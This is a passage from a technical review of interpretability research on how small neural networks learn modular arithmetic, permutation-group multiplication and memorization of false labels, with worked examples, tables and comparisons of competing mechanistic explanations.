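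Furuta and colleagues instead emphasize whether a polynomial factors into sums or differences of a and b. That criterion is less reliable, since they classify a² + ab + b² as non-factorizable even though it equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b) modulo 97.

High accuracy on the polynomials that don't fit may not mean that a network has learned the rule. For a² + ab + b², accuracy was 34% after training on 30% of the table, 47% with 40% and 56% with 50%. These figures are only slightly above the share of withheld cells whose mirror image, with a and b swapped, was in the training data. For a³ + ab, the transformers grokked with p = 97 but not with 59 or 113, which Furuta and colleagues found surprising. A symmetry may be the reason. Since 35³ = 1 modulo 97, replacing a with 35a and b with 35²b leaves the answer unchanged. Modulo 59 or 113, the only number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself.

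No one has proved the conjecture for ordinary training. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) proves a classification of the same form, but for an exactly solvable model with holomorphic activations, which are smooth functions of complex numbers.

### Two measures of Fourier structure

Furuta and colleagues define two measures to compare operations. Fourier frequency density is the share of cosine and sine components more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind. The Fourier coefficient ratio divides the weaker of the cosine and sine at each frequency by the stronger and averages the results. For addition, the density of the embedding fell as the network grokked, while the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1 and the ratio fell, because cosines came to dominate.

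Both measures use numerical order, so relabeling explains much of the results. Multiplication spreads each wave over all the frequencies, which keeps the density high. Zero may cause part of the cosine bias, because a separate value at x = 0 adds equally to every cosine and to no sine. For a² + b², the embedding was dense and mostly cosines, while the output weights had only a few strong frequencies. The conjectured form predicts this. The network needs waves in a², which contain no sines because they have the same value at a and −a, but the sum needs no relabeling. The pattern for ab + b, where both measures fell, is harder to explain. Furuta and colleagues interpret it as a mixture of addition and multiplication.

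### Transfer between operations

Furuta and colleagues also froze parts of a trained transformer and trained the rest on another operation. Embeddings trained on addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but swapping embeddings between addition and multiplication prevented grokking. Networks with frozen random embeddings still grokked, so freezing alone didn't prevent it. A random embedding contains some of every wave, whereas a trained addition embedding keeps only a few ordinary waves, which can't be combined into a wave in the logarithm.

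However, when they froze the attention and neurons and retrained the embedding and output layer, reusing the layers from addition sped up learning multiplication, and vice versa. This is good evidence for the logarithm account, which implies that the middle of the network adds angles in both cases and only the labels differ. The middle layers from subtraction worked for some polynomials, such as (a + b)² + a + b, but not for addition or multiplication. They also failed when reused for subtraction itself, so little can be inferred from their failure on the other two operations about how the algorithms differ.

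Transfer from addition helped less with harder polynomials. A frozen addition embedding let networks learn 2a + b from 30% of the table instead of 50%. But networks never learned (a + b)³ from 30% with frozen middle layers from addition, although they could when trained from scratch. Training on several operations at once had mixed effects. Networks needed more than 30% of the data to learn addition, subtraction and multiplication together, while a² + ab + b² became easier to learn alongside a² + b² and (a + b)², possibly because it is half their sum.

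## Does the mechanism carry over to other groups?

Relabeling turns multiplication and many polynomials into addition, but it doesn't work for every operation. It fails for carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another, for example, because the order of the rearrangements can change the result, while the order of the numbers in a sum can't. Researchers have trained small networks on rearrangements to find out how much of the mechanism is specific to addition. Three teams studied nearly identical networks, and each explained them differently.

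### Groups and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must change nothing when combined with others, and every element must have another that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition mod p. The rearrangements, or permutations, of n objects also form a group, called Sₙ. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other. S₅ has 120 elements, so the table of all its pairwise combinations has 14,400 cells.

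Three objects are in places 1, 2 and 3. The operation a swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, b swaps those in places 2 and 3, and ab means a followed by b. Under ab, the object in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3, the object in place 2 moves to place 1, and the object in place 3 moves to place 2. In the opposite order, the object in place 1 would end up in place 2.

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For permutations, one can put a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends i to j, and 0 everywhere else. In the example, multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab:

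$$\rho(a)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(b)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(a)\rho(b)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The n × n permutation matrices for Sₙ leave any list of equal numbers unchanged. Removing that one-dimensional part leaves the standard representation, whose matrices have n − 1 rows. For S₃, these smaller matrices are the rotations and reflections that map an equilateral triangle onto itself.

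A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, whose matrices have 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows. One of the two smallest is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

For addition mod an odd p, the irreducible representations are rotations, one for each frequency, plus a trivial one that assigns 1 to every number:

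$$\rho_k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos w_kx&-\sin w_kx\\ \sin w_kx&\cos w_kx\end{pmatrix}.$$

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. The embedding converts a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(ab), and the output layer gives each candidate c the score

$$\text{tr}\bigl(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr),$$

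where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product inside the brackets is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. If ρ assigns a different matrix to every element, no other candidate scores as high.

The Clock is the special case in which ρ is a rotation. If x and y are the angles of a and b, the top left entry of ρ(a)ρ(b) is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the entry below it is sin x cos y + cos x sin y. These are the two identities from the Clock, so the product is a rotation by $w_k(a+b)$. Multiplying by $\rho_k(c)^{-1}$ rotates back by $w_kc$, so the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

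Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal on a network for S₅ with 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs. The network used only the sign and standard representations. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this fit lowered the loss by 70%. Of the neurons, 119 worked with the standard representation, seven with the sign representation, and two never fired.

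Terms in ρ(ab) made up only 11.3% of the variance of the 119 standard neurons, but removing them raised the loss from 2.4 · 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of 4.8 from guessing. The researchers also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the activations.

### What recurred and what varied

They then trained transformers and networks without attention on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination of architecture and group. The groups were addition mod 113 and mod 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five objects (S₅) and of six (S₆), and the even permutations of five objects.

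Every kind of network relied on a few irreducible representations, which on average explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights. Removing the terms in ρ(ab) made every kind of network worse than guessing. Keeping only those terms usually did little harm, but for modular addition it raised the average loss, in the worst case from 1.7 · 10⁻⁷ to 0.255. This increase doesn't fit the paper's summary that performance was unaffected.

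Networks learned different representations depending on the seed, just as they learn different key frequencies in modular addition. Among 50 networks for S₅, most used two representations, typically the sign and the standard one, but some used more. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than networks without attention. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality holds only in a weak form, where networks share a family of solutions but differ in which ones they learn.

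### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They noticed that each input's contribution to a neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the permutations that leave place 1 alone. Each coset of this subgroup contains all the permutations that send 1 to the same place. The permutations that leave place 3 alone form another subgroup, which gives cosets of permutations that send the same place to 3.

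Here is a neuron of this kind for S₃. Its input from a is 2, 0 or −2 if a sends 1 to 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Its input from b is −2, 0 or 2 if b sends 1, 2 or 3 to 3, respectively. The table shows the sum of the two inputs.

| | b sends 1 to 3 | b sends 2 to 3 | b sends 3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a sends 1 to 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| a sends 1 to 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when ab sends 1 to 3. So when the neuron fires, ab does not send 1 to 3, and the output weights lower the scores of all candidates that do. ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero for the three negative sums, but a second neuron with the opposite signs fires for those.

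S₃ has nine conditions of the form "i goes to j", and S₅ has 25. Knowing which of them hold for the product is enough to identify it. Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets. When they removed the neurons that didn't, accuracy on S₅ stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks.

### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The neurons in this example would produce much of the evidence for matrix multiplication even though they never multiply two matrices. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. The number of cosets that contain both ab and c equals that number of objects, so logits based on cosets will also correlate with the trace.

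The embeddings look the same too. The example neuron's input from a is a weighted sum of the entries in the first row of a's permutation matrix. The weights are 2, 0 and −2, which add up to zero, so the input belongs entirely to the standard representation.

Even the recovered matrices are compatible with a mechanism based on cosets. The example neuron's output, averaged over all pairs (a, b) with a given product ab, is 0 if ab sends 1 to 3 and 4/3 otherwise. This average is a constant minus a multiple of one entry in the permutation matrix of ab. Removing the terms in ρ(ab) would also ruin a network that uses cosets, because the output layer only adds up activations, and some of those must depend on the product.

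Chughtai and colleagues tested their explanation against the logits, embeddings, activations and ablations, but did not establish how ReLU produced the result. An explanation can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about how the network computes its answer.

Stander and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing their networks in ways that should have predictable effects on coset circuits. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later repeated these interventions on addition mod 53 in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Because 53 is prime, that group has no cosets a coset circuit could use. (The approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues are a different idea.) The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

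| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 to the activations | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 to the activations | 98% | 83.17% |

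The effects go in the same direction in both columns, so they are only weak evidence for cosets. Some of them would follow from almost any algorithm. In S₅, for example, swapping the embeddings makes a network compute ba instead of ab.

The distinct values inside the neurons are better evidence for the coset account, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect them. But the coset account does not constrain these values enough. Many choices of values cancel when ab sends 1 to 3, and some of these would make the neuron fire too weakly in the other cases to be useful.

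### A shared set of values

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that connects the neurons. For each representation, a network learns a set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set, that the representation's matrices only permute. For the standard representation of S₃, the set can be the three corners of a triangle, and for S₅, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, and all the neurons in a circuit measure them along the same direction. In the example, that direction gives places 1, 2 and 3 the heights h = 2, 0 and −2. The neuron for "i goes to j" receives the height of the place where a sends i, minus the height of the place that b sends to j. Apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, the score of c is

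$$-\sum_{i,j}\,[c(i)=j]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(h(a(i))-h(b^{-1}(j))\bigr),$$

where a(i) is the place where a sends i, and b⁻¹(j) is the place that b sends to j.

For the right answer, every difference in this sum is zero. For a wrong answer, the differences still add up to zero, but some are positive, and those lower the score. The next table gives the scores for the a and b above, with each candidate written as the places it sends 1, 2 and 3.

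| Candidate | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the neurons | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Trace | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The trace explains 80% of the variance in the neurons' scores, even though it gives the fourth candidate the same value as the second and third. A network that doesn't compute the trace exactly might therefore produce the 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues measured for S₅.

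Both earlier observations are correct under this account. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights has the new structure if and only if it uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. The account adds a description of how the neurons fit together. It also explains why the absolute value works so well. The differences add up to zero, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the gaps between the scores.

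### What the proofs guarantee

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. In this network, changing the input pair only rearranges the logits among the candidate answers, so the program can find the margin by which the correct answer wins from a single pair. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones for each pair. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must get that pair right. A wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

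Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. The average guarantee was 50.4%. The program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, not counting the time spent finding the explanation for each network. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. That isn't strong evidence against the coset account, because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their translation of it into a proof may have produced guarantees that were too low.

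On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the new explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one direction, and these networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. In others, the neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier papers, so confirming those properties would not have revealed that nearly half the networks worked differently. The new explanation also failed for 48% of networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five objects.

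### Which representations a network learns

The size of the ρ-sets may explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. S₅ has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, and networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which Chughtai and colleagues never saw a network learn, would need 400 neurons, but their network had 128.

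But the size of the ρ-sets doesn't explain why networks that differ only in their random seed learn different representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem for mathematicians.

Researchers have also begun to study how networks learn these representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* points out that a theory for non-commutative groups has to track matrices of linked coefficients instead of separate waves. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the task to sequences of elements and reports that networks learn a group's Fourier features one after another, in order of importance. These groups are all finite, but *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group generated by reflections, where there is no complete table of products to check.

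## What happens inside the network when some labels are wrong?

The networks discussed so far trained on correct answers, so their output on a training sum didn't show whether they had memorized the answer or computed it. A wrong answer in the training data can show the difference. If the data for a network with p = 97 lists 20 as the answer to 3 + 8, the network can give that answer only by memorizing it.

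In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used wrong labels to find out which neurons memorize and which add. Most of their networks had Gromov's design, with one layer of 500 squaring neurons, and p was 97. They trained each network with a squared loss on 10 to 90% of the addition table, and replaced up to 90% of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 96. They also varied the regularization, using weight decay, dropout and batch normalization.

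In the main example, the network trained on half the addition table, or about 4,700 sums. About 1,650 of these (35%) had random labels. Without regularization, the network learned nearly all the training labels, including the false ones, and still got nearly all the unseen sums right.

### How one network can do both

The network can still learn to add because the false labels for any given sum are scattered over many different numbers. For example, about 48 of the training sums have 20 as their true answer. About 31 of these are labeled 20, and the labels of the other 17 are scattered among the 97 possible answers. The waves in a + b − c from Gromov's solution give the same scores to all pairs with the same sum, so they fit these labels best when 20 scores highest. Unseen pairs with that sum then get the right answer too.

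To fit a false label as well, the network has to raise that label's score for one pair without changing its answers for other pairs. Morwani and colleagues' cell-by-cell network does this with two neurons per cell, so it would need 3,300 neurons to store 1,650 false labels. In a network with only 500 neurons, each memorizing neuron must therefore contribute to many false labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* notes that the weights for the two inputs must also differ, or the network can't memorize different labels for (3, 8) and (8, 3).

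Both parts are visible in the logits. For the mislabeled training examples that Doshi and colleagues plotted, the logits had one peak at the right answer and another at the false label. Without regularization, the peak at the false label was higher. With moderate weight decay, the two peaks were about equally high, and with strong weight decay, the peak at the false label nearly disappeared.

### The inverse participation ratio

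A neuron that helps to add should have weights with a single frequency, while a neuron that stores unrelated labels has no reason to. To measure this, Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which physicists use to describe how concentrated a wave is in space. For a list of weights with amplitude $r_k$ at frequency k, it is

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k r_k^4}{\left(\sum_k r_k^2\right)^2}.$$

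If m frequencies have the same amplitude r and the others are absent, the numerator is $mr^4$ and the denominator is $m^2r^4$, so the IPR is 1/m. A neuron with one frequency scores 1, and a neuron with all 48 frequencies at equal amplitude scores 0.02. Random weights score about 0.04 on average, because some frequencies are stronger than others by chance. If 90% of the squared amplitude is at one frequency and the rest is spread evenly, the IPR is 0.81. Doshi and colleagues calculated the IPR for each neuron's two lists of input weights and its list of output weights, and averaged the three values.

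IPR values from different papers aren't always comparable. The complex form of the Fourier transform lists every cosine twice, at k and at p − k, and counting both entries cuts the IPR in half, so a pure wave scores 0.5 instead of 1. A high IPR also doesn't show how a network came to generalize. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports an average IPR of 0.43 for a network that grokked modular addition and 0.53 for one that learned it steadily.

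In the network that had learned both the rule and the false labels, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. Doshi and colleagues hypothesized that the high-IPR neurons add and the low-IPR neurons memorize.

### Removing each kind of neuron

They tested this by removing neurons from the trained network one at a time, starting with either the highest or the lowest IPR. The table shows how each kind of accuracy changed as they removed the neurons in one group.

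| Neurons removed | False training labels | True training labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Lowest IPR first | falls to near 0% | stays high | stays high |
| Highest IPR first | stays high | falls | falls |

When the lowest-IPR neurons were removed first, accuracy over all the training labels levelled off at about 65%, the share of labels that were true. Since the network still predicted the true labels correctly, it must have stopped reproducing almost all the false ones. Removing the highest-IPR neurons first also lowered accuracy on the true training labels, so the network had been computing many of those answers even though it could have memorized them.

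The result was different in a network with moderate weight decay, which reproduced only some of the false labels. Removing its high-IPR neurons made it reproduce more of them. The low-IPR neurons had evidently stored these additional labels, but the high-IPR neurons had outweighed the low-IPR neurons' effect on the output.

Doshi and colleagues repeated the pruning on networks with up to 10,000 neurons, averaging over 40 random seeds. The number of neurons needed to keep answering unseen pairs correctly grew more slowly than the width, so wider networks could do without a larger share of their neurons.

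The division is less sharp than these accuracies make it look. The loss also depends on how well the unwanted waves from the squaring neurons cancel, and Doshi and colleagues found that the low-IPR neurons help cancel them when there is little or no weight decay. So the low-IPR neurons also help with addition, although the right answer usually still gets the highest score without them.

### When the network overrides false labels

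Doshi and colleagues sorted their networks into regimes by accuracy. The table gives the cut-offs for 35% false labels.

| Regime | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen pairs | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | memorized |
| Partial inversion | 70–90% | at least 90% | partly memorized |
| Full inversion | below 70% | at least 90% | overridden |
| Memorization | at least 90% | below 90% | memorized |
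| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | mostly not memorized |

"Inversion" means that the network is more accurate on unseen pairs than on its training labels. It gives the true answer to sums that were falsely labelled in training, which counts as an error against the training labels. In general, the cut-off for full inversion is five percentage points above the share of true labels. The definitions overlap when fewer than 15% of the labels are false. At 5%, for example, a network that ignored every false label would have a training accuracy of 95%, which fits both coexistence and full inversion.

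More training data makes networks more resistant to false labels. With plenty of data, partial inversion occurred even without explicit regularization. Networks trained with too little data or too many false labels memorized all their training examples and did no better than chance on unseen pairs.

Increasing the weight decay moved the main example from coexistence (at 0) to partial inversion (at 5) and full inversion (at 15). Low-IPR neurons became rarer and had almost disappeared at 15. A network that reaches full inversion first learns the rule and all its labels, then later loses the false labels, and its training accuracy suddenly drops from 100% to 65%. At a weight decay of 20, the network also learned to add, but its weights then shrank until its answers were no better than chance. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting, and saw it only with activation functions like squaring and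 with training methods that adapt the step size for each weight.

Dropout also replaced low-IPR neurons with high-IPR ones. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this is because the wave solution can have spare neurons, while memorized answers have none. With 500 neurons and 48 frequencies, each frequency can have about ten neurons, so switching some off at random does little harm. However, too much dropout kept the network from learning either the rule or all the labels.

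Batch normalization standardizes each neuron's output over a batch of training examples, then multiplies it by a learned factor. The low-IPR neurons remained but received smaller factors than the high-IPR neurons, which reduced their influence on the answer. Small batches probably account for some of the benefit, since reducing the batch size increased inversion even without batch normalization.

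The loss and activation function also affect how well networks resist false labels. With cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss, networks were more sensitive to false labels, and inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay. ReLU networks needed more regularization than squaring networks, and dropout helped them little. Widening ReLU networks from 500 to 5,000 neurons greatly improved their resistance to false labels, whereas widening made squaring networks slightly worse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also reports that once ReLU networks were large enough to fit every false label, making them wider kept improving their accuracy on unseen pairs, while squaring networks stopped improving.

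### Adding and memorizing in the same neuron

The same experiments are the most direct test of whether the neurons divide into two kinds. The researchers trained ReLU networks with up to 4,097 neurons on half the table for p = 113, with up to 80% false labels. Even at 80%, the right answer is still the most common label for each sum, at 20% compared with 0.7% for each wrong answer.

They compared two ways of recovering the rule from a trained network. The first was to prune neurons with low IPR, as Doshi and colleagues had done. The second, frequency filtration, keeps every neuron but reduces each one's weights to a single wave, at the strongest frequency in that neuron's output weights. With 80% false labels, filtration raised accuracy on unseen pairs to nearly 100%, while the discarded parts of the weights, used on their own, mainly reproduced the false labels. Pruning helped much less,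 especially when many labels were false. Filtering after pruning also worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the pruned neurons must have contained part of the rule.

Within a single neuron in these networks, one frequency in the weights helps to add, and the remaining frequencies help to memorize. The two parts can't be separated exactly, because ReLU acts on the sum of all the frequencies. Their separate outputs therefore don't add up to the original output.

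Both methods also depend on knowing what the solution looks like. Removing low-IPR neurons didn't noticeably help networks trained on multiplication, where useful neurons are periodic in the logarithm of the input, so their Fourier spectra look spread out when the inputs are in numerical order. Ranking neurons by their largest possible effect on a logit worked better for these networks.

Swaroop found the rule even in networks that got almost every unseen pair wrong. In the same kind of ReLU network that had learned square waves, accuracy on unseen pairs fell to 55% with 10% false labels and to 0.4% with 30%. Swaroop rebuilt the weights from each neuron's frequency and phases, as for the networks trained on true labels. The waves again had equal size, but this time those for the inputs were square. The rebuilt versions of the worst networks got 95.8% of unseen pairs right. The same procedure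 gave only chance accuracy on random weights, so it doesn't create the rule by itself.

Swaroop also rebuilt networks trained on true labels at the point when they had just memorized their training sums, giving all the waves equal size. The originals got no unseen pairs right, but the rebuilt networks got 85% right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But making the waves equal is a large part of that sharpening. When Swaroop kept the learned sizes and biases, accuracy at this stage was only 37 to 63% across the noise levels. The frequencies and phases were largely in place, but the network still had to strengthen the weak waves.

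### Which does the network learn first?

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also reports that networks learn false labels slightly faster than true ones at the very start of training. It proposes that this happens because each step can reduce the loss more per example on the smaller set of false labels. This may hold for modular addition, but the supporting experiment on images of handwritten digits is unconvincing. After one pass through the data, the network matched 10.9% of the false labels and 2.9% of the true ones. If each false label is a random choice among the nine wrong digits, a network that is wrong 97.1% of the time will match 10.8% of them without memorizing any.

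In ordinary addition, a network can learn the rule before it learns the false labels. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained four-layer transformers to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers false. By step 4,000, the network gave the true answer to nearly all the sums with false labels. It began to learn the false answers only after step 5,000.

### Transformers and larger networks

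Evidence for separate neurons is weaker in transformers. Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay made the embeddings of one-layer transformers more periodic and helped the models override false labels, but they report no pruning experiments on transformers. Dropout mostly stopped the transformers from learning. They also tested three-layer ReLU networks. When these networks used batch normalization, their high-IPR neurons tended to be near the output instead of the input, and they always memorized the false labels.

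*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* includes one small test of filtration on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the false labels from 100% to 36.8%. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the network still reproduced more than a third of the false labels, so filtration separated memorization from generalization much less completely than in the two-layer networks.

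Transformers can also be sensitive to false labels. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table with some of the labels shuffled. The transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but with 20% or more they did not grok within 60,000 steps. Tang and colleagues studied the shape of the embeddings rather than individual neurons.

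In the transformers of Du and colleagues, memorization consisted of small exceptions in the activation patterns of neurons that the network already used for addition. For about half of the sums with false labels, the true answer was still detectable partway through the network, even though the network output the false one. For 3536 + 4028, which was falsely labeled 6108, one neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 after it, while its broader pattern over other sums hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the later layers' neuron activations with those from before memorization, the network lost most of the false answers but still added correctly.

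Outside arithmetic, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that switching off a few neurons, scattered over many layers, was enough to change a network's prediction for a mislabelled example, while correctly labelled examples required many more. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the curvature of the loss along each direction in a language model's weights to identify the directions linked to memorization. Removing those directions greatly reduced recitation of training text and left general logical reasoning intact, but consistently made the models worse at arithmetic.

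## How completely has the mechanism been explained?

Reducing each neuron to its strongest wave recovers the addition rule, even from networks trained on many incorrect labels. But neurons also contain weaker waves even when every label is correct, and researchers disagree about how much of this remaining activity an explanation has to cover.

Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm in their transformer. This claim is reasonable for the algorithm, which they state exactly, but less so for the network. For 79 of the 512 neurons, no formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance, and the sum of cosines left about 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. The network can answer correctly without that 5%, since the loss fell when the sum of cosines replaced the real logits. But when Nanda and colleagues replaced the other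 433 neurons with formulas, they left the 79 running as before, so that test doesn't show what the 79 contribute.

The nonlinear steps were harder to explain than the linear ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the softmax's nonlinearity barely matters in attention. A linear approximation explains 97.5% of the softmax's variance, and using it instead lowered the loss from 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 · 10⁻⁷. They had no such substitute for ReLU, so they ran the network on all 12,769 input pairs and fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs. Nanda and Lieberum's approximation explains how one ReLU can produce a product of cosines, but not why hundreds of neurons together produce clean waves in a + b.

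### Neurons as sample points

Yip and colleagues argue that describing a network by running every input through it treats the ReLU layer as a black box. For networks that use the Pizza algorithm, they instead interpret the layer as performing numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies one rectangle and the rectangles' total area approximates the area under a curve.

Take the neurons of one frequency, and write w for its angular step. A neuron with input phase φ has output phase 2φ. Its input is

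$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos(s+\varphi),\qquad s=\frac{w(a+b)}{2},$$

where s is the direction of the midpoint between a and b. The first factor is the same for all these neurons, so it can wait. If the phases cover the whole circle densely, the sum over neurons approaches an integral over φ:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\cos(s+\varphi)\bigr)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi.$$

Now let θ = s + φ and u = w(a + b − c), which turns the output weight into cos(2θ − u). ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves

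$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\bigl(\cos2\theta\cos u+\sin2\theta\sin u\bigr)\,d\theta.$$

The sine term takes opposite values at θ and −θ, so it integrates to zero. In the remaining term, cos θ cos 2θ equals half of cos θ + cos 3θ, and its integral is ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔. The result is

$$\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The factor that depends on a − b appears in the result as its absolute value, because a negative sign only shifts every φ by half a turn, which leaves the integral unchanged.

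Five evenly spaced neurons already come close to the integral. The table shows them adding 6 + 7 on the twelve-hour clock at frequency 1, where s is 195 degrees and the right answer is 1. It leaves out the distance factor of 0.97.

| Phase φ | cos(s + φ) | After ReLU | Output weight for answer 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.966 | 0 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 72° | −0.052 | 0 | −0.995 | 0 |
| 144° | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.743 | 0.694 |
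| 216° | 0.629 | 0.629 | −0.208 | −0.131 |
| 288° | −0.545 | 0 | −0.407 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.563. Each rectangle is 1.257 radians wide, a fifth of the circle, so the estimated area is 0.707, compared with an exact value of 0.667. The estimates for the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 are 0.607 and 0.618, compared with an exact value of 0.577 for both, so the right answer still has the highest estimate.

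In an appendix, Yip and colleagues extend the calculation to neurons that also contain a wave of twice the main frequency. The result is still cos w(a + b − c) multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b. Evenly spread phases therefore produce the right wave for a family of neurons, whose details affect only that factor.

### How tight the bounds are

The integral is useful only if the real sum stays close to it. Yip and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention for p = 59, whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22. They measured the difference between the sum and the integral by trying all the inputs, and also derived an upper limit on it from the weights alone. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting limit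 holds for every a, b and c. The table gives errors relative to the average size of the integral, and only for the part of ReLU that acts as an absolute value.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The actual errors are good evidence for the integral, though they are not much smaller than the 6% in the five-neuron example. The trained phases are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the spacing is nearly as uneven as it would be for random phases.

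The guaranteed limits on the error are much weaker evidence. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100% as informative, because guessing that the integral is zero gives an error of 100%. But these limits don't guarantee correct answers. If the four frequencies have equal weight and a = b, the right answer's score is 4 and the best wrong answer's is 1.89, a lead of 2.11. Errors at the guaranteed limits could change that lead by up to 2.8, whereas the actual errors could change it by only about 0.2. Yip and colleagues say the limits are loose because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they could not calculate this cancellation efficiently.

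Restricting the analysis to the absolute value also tightens the error bound. ReLU(x) equals |x|/2 + x/2, and the x/2 term contributes nothing to the integral. When Yip and colleagues analyze all of ReLU instead, the error bound for frequency 12 is about 130% of the integral's average size, which is larger than the error from guessing zero. The bounds for the other three frequencies are between 81% and 95%.

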